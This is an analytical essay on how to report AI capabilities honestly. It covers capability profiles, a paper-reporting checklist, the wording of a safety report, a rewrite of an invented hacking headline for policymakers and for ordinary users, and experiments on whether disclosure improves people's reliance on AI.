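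Morris and colleagues want developers to add capability profiles to these documents. Of their three bases for choosing tasks, cognitive abilities may suit researchers, practical skills may suit ordinary users, and records of what people use AI for may suit policymakers.

Practical skills seem the best thing to report to someone who has just seen a model fail. A shopkeeper can judge whether to trust the model's stock count from "counted the objects correctly in one photograph out of five", but not from a bar labelled "visual reasoning" that falls one standard deviation below the human average.

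Morris and colleagues also suggest that a model could warn users about its own weaknesses or recommend a more suitable model, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, so a warning that one task is riskier than another might be useful. These models worked without extended reasoning, and newer ones may do better. For now, a measured failure rate is safer to rely on than a model's own estimate.

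### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for research papers that test language models. It covers the exact model version, test dates, tools, prompts, number of runs and other settings. The final item is whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

The compulsory core is three items: the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and the "capability frame", which is the kind of system the paper claims to describe. A paper that tests a small, cheap model can pass if it claims to describe an ordinary deployed product, but not if it claims to describe the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting the core would take about two sentences. For example, a paper might state: "We tested gpt-5.4-mini with reasoning off. Our conclusions apply to low-cost models in ordinary use, not to the strongest models available."

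Among 3,052 papers with analysable full text, only 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied. The share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Most papers (71.9%) described their prompts, but only 5.6% of papers testing a model that could use tools disclosed whether it had used any.

The core would greatly reduce the risk of readers confusing one system with another, but it leaves out the other practices in the table. It doesn't require the number of runs, so a paper could pass with only one run per question. None of the 13 items requires tasks that people find easy and the model fails, or a result that would change the conclusion.

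Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their rules for rejecting a paper also conflict. Their paper proposes rejection if any of the three core items is missing, while the separate specification bases rejection on the exact version and the test date. The test date seems worth including under either rule, because it lets readers work out which newer models the researchers could not have tested.

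A checklist for methods sections also won't help people who read only the headline. Gringras and Salahshoor have built a web tool that could help journalists by taking a paper's identifier and reporting how far behind the frontier the paper's model was. They plan to repeat their audit in 2028, which will show whether reporting has improved but not whether the checklist was the reason.

### The wording of the International AI Safety Report

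The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written for governments, calls AI capabilities "jagged" and immediately gives examples. Leading systems answer expert-level questions in maths and science but struggle to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. The examples are more useful than the label because readers can picture them and testers can check them. The counting example still held in November.

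The paper also gives time horizons for software tasks at both 50% and 80% success. But its list of key developments says that agents can "reliably complete" some tasks of about half an hour, based on a success rate of 80%. A later passage says that 80% is probably too low for many workplaces to let agents work unsupervised. "Four times out of five" would have been clearer than "reliably" and nearly as short.

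The weakest format is a table of what most experts agree AI can and cannot do. In February, the "cannot" row of one such table included carrying out multi-day projects independently and solving maths problems that require novel insight. Both entries were out of date by November. The review containing the table describes such reviews as "static snapshots" and warns that it is hard to prove that a system can't do something, because results depend on the prompts and test examples. A dated entry, such as "No system had done this in published tests by early 2026", would have remained true.

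### A headline rewritten

Take an invented headline: "GPT-6 Astra can hack any company without human help." A version for a policymaker might read:

In a test published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated company network without human help in all 11 runs it completed. The AI Security Institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model an unintended head start. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. The company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested both models on real software and devices. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and it avoided detection about half the time, no better than Sol. These results are strong evidence that Astra is better than Sol at attacking undefended systems, but weak evidence about networks whose staff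 respond to alarms. Astra did badly on one test of counting objects in pictures, though well on another. The failure would matter to an attack only if some step depended on such counting. If Astra failed on the same network without the setup error, or on several new networks of similar difficulty, we should lower our estimate of its ability to attack undefended systems.

The biggest change is to "any company", since the institute tested only one simulated network. Irregular's results also support this change, because they cover many targets and Astra failed on most of them. A count replaces "can". "100%" would sound too certain, because eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with any success rate above about 71% on the simulated network. "Completed" stays because none of the counted runs stopped early.

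The rewrite mentions the safeguards, the missing defenders and the setup error because each affects how far the result applies to a real attack. It keeps "without human help" because that is true once testers have given the model a goal and network access. The comparison with Sol shows the gain that the headline only implies. The sentences on counting address the failure readers may already have seen, and include the better result so that the weakness doesn't look more certain than it is.

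An ordinary user has different decisions to make:

> In a British government test, the AI model GPT-6 Astra broke into a practice company network on its own. The testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking, and nobody was guarding the network. The free version of ChatGPT uses a different, weaker model. Being good at hacking doesn't make an AI good at everything: Astra did badly on one test of counting things in pictures, so it's worth checking any answer that matters to you. Criminals may get similar tools within months, which is a good reason to install security updates promptly.

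This version leaves out most of the figures because few users would act differently if the count were 9 out of 11. It keeps the difference between the models because many people will assume the news is about the chatbot on their phone. It also warns against inferring from the hacking result that everyday answers will be right, which is the reverse of the sceptic's mistake. The advice about updates gives readers something to do, and it is sound even if the result turns out to be less impressive than it looks, because criminals still use old flaws that updates fix.

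### "It can't even do this simple thing"

A short reply to someone who has seen a model fail might be:

> You're right that it miscounted. If it keeps doing that, I wouldn't use it for anything that depends on counting. But I'd check whether it's the same model as the one in the news. Even if it is, we can't infer much from its bad counting about whether it can break into a network, and testers have measured that directly. Better reasons to doubt their result are that they used only one network and nobody was defending it.

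The reply concedes the failure before it mentions model versions, because "you're using the wrong one" is an annoying answer to someone who just got bad advice. It can also be wrong, as it would be for Astra's counting. The concession should be larger when the failure is in the field being discussed. If the person had watched a model invent a security flaw, the honest reply would be that this counts against the model's skill at finding flaws, and that the next question is how often it happens.

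### Evidence that disclosure improves judgement

Some kinds of disclosure help people make better decisions, but there is little evidence that capability profiles do. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant large experiment. Its 330 participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, assess loan applications and identify skin cancer. For each decision, they could rely on themselves or choose one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Some participants saw nothing about the systems' quality, while others saw an accuracy score for each.

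The score was an imperfect guide because it left out the quality of each system's data, which also affected the system's performance. Even so, it reduced the odds of choosing a poor system by about 91% when few systems were poor, 60% when more were, and 55% when most were. Participants also earned clearly more in the first two cases, but not in the third.

The scores didn't change how often people chose to use an AI system. One group saw full information and could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, but handed over only 57.7% of its decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. A simple score helped people choose between systems but did much less to help them decide when to rely on one. The score also described the exact task they faced, whereas a published profile usually describes tasks that only resemble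 the reader's.

Stringham and colleagues tested something closer to a list of known failures. Twenty people looked at 20 questions and decided whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen got better at predicting when the model would fail.

But the lessons sometimes lowered accuracy, from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because participants applied warnings where they didn't fit. The study also had no untaught group for comparison, so practice may explain part of the gain. The participants were doctoral students and their friends, recruited after a pilot with online workers went badly. Ordinary readers might find the same information harder to use.

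An earlier study that used the same lessons found that people did not answer more questions correctly with the model's help. The two results are compatible, since people can know that a model will probably be wrong without knowing the right answer. Better predictions are more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe a claim about a model.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more, but the number of functions shown had no reliable effect on their trust.

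In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been correct about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% of the questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done much better by copying all its answers. Adding an explanation did not improve their accuracy further. The test statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants.

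None of these experiments tested whether a better announcement helps people who have just seen a model fail. A test could adapt the design of *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which shows one group no examples of an AI's predictions and other groups confident examples, unconfident examples or both. A further group sees both and also learns that small changes to an image can alter the prediction. Researchers could show everyone the same counting failure, vary the announcement about hacking in the same way, and ask people to predict how the model will do on new counting and hacking tasks. The best format would be the one that made people's predictions most accurate, even if it left them less impressed.

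### Too much information

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may confuse users, and the misapplied warnings in Stringham and colleagues' study suggest this worry is realistic. Longer descriptions may make things worse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether it was right or wrong. Citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers.

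Both findings concern explanations of single answers, so they may not apply to profiles. Still, it seems wise to open with one claim, one relevant failure and a link to the source, and to leave the full profile for readers who want it. The way the system is presented may also matter, since fewer people over-adopted Dreyfuss and Raux's AI when it appeared as a black box than when it was called Morgan.

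### When "uneven" becomes an excuse

A developer could also use a profile to dismiss every embarrassing result by saying that AI is known to be uneven. This would make the claimed capability impossible to test. If a strong model and a weak one are equally likely to fail an item, they are also equally likely to pass it. So a company that says the 140 hacking challenges Astra failed are no evidence of weakness can't cite the 86 it solved on the same test as evidence of strength.

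Uneven ability is a reasonable explanation for a model's failures when testers can use it to predict which related tasks the model will get right. If a developer claims that its model miscounts only because it has trouble with pictures, the model should count correctly when the same objects appear as a written list. Testers can check that in an afternoon. If the model miscounts the list too, the problem is wider than the developer claimed, and the model's ability profile needs correcting.
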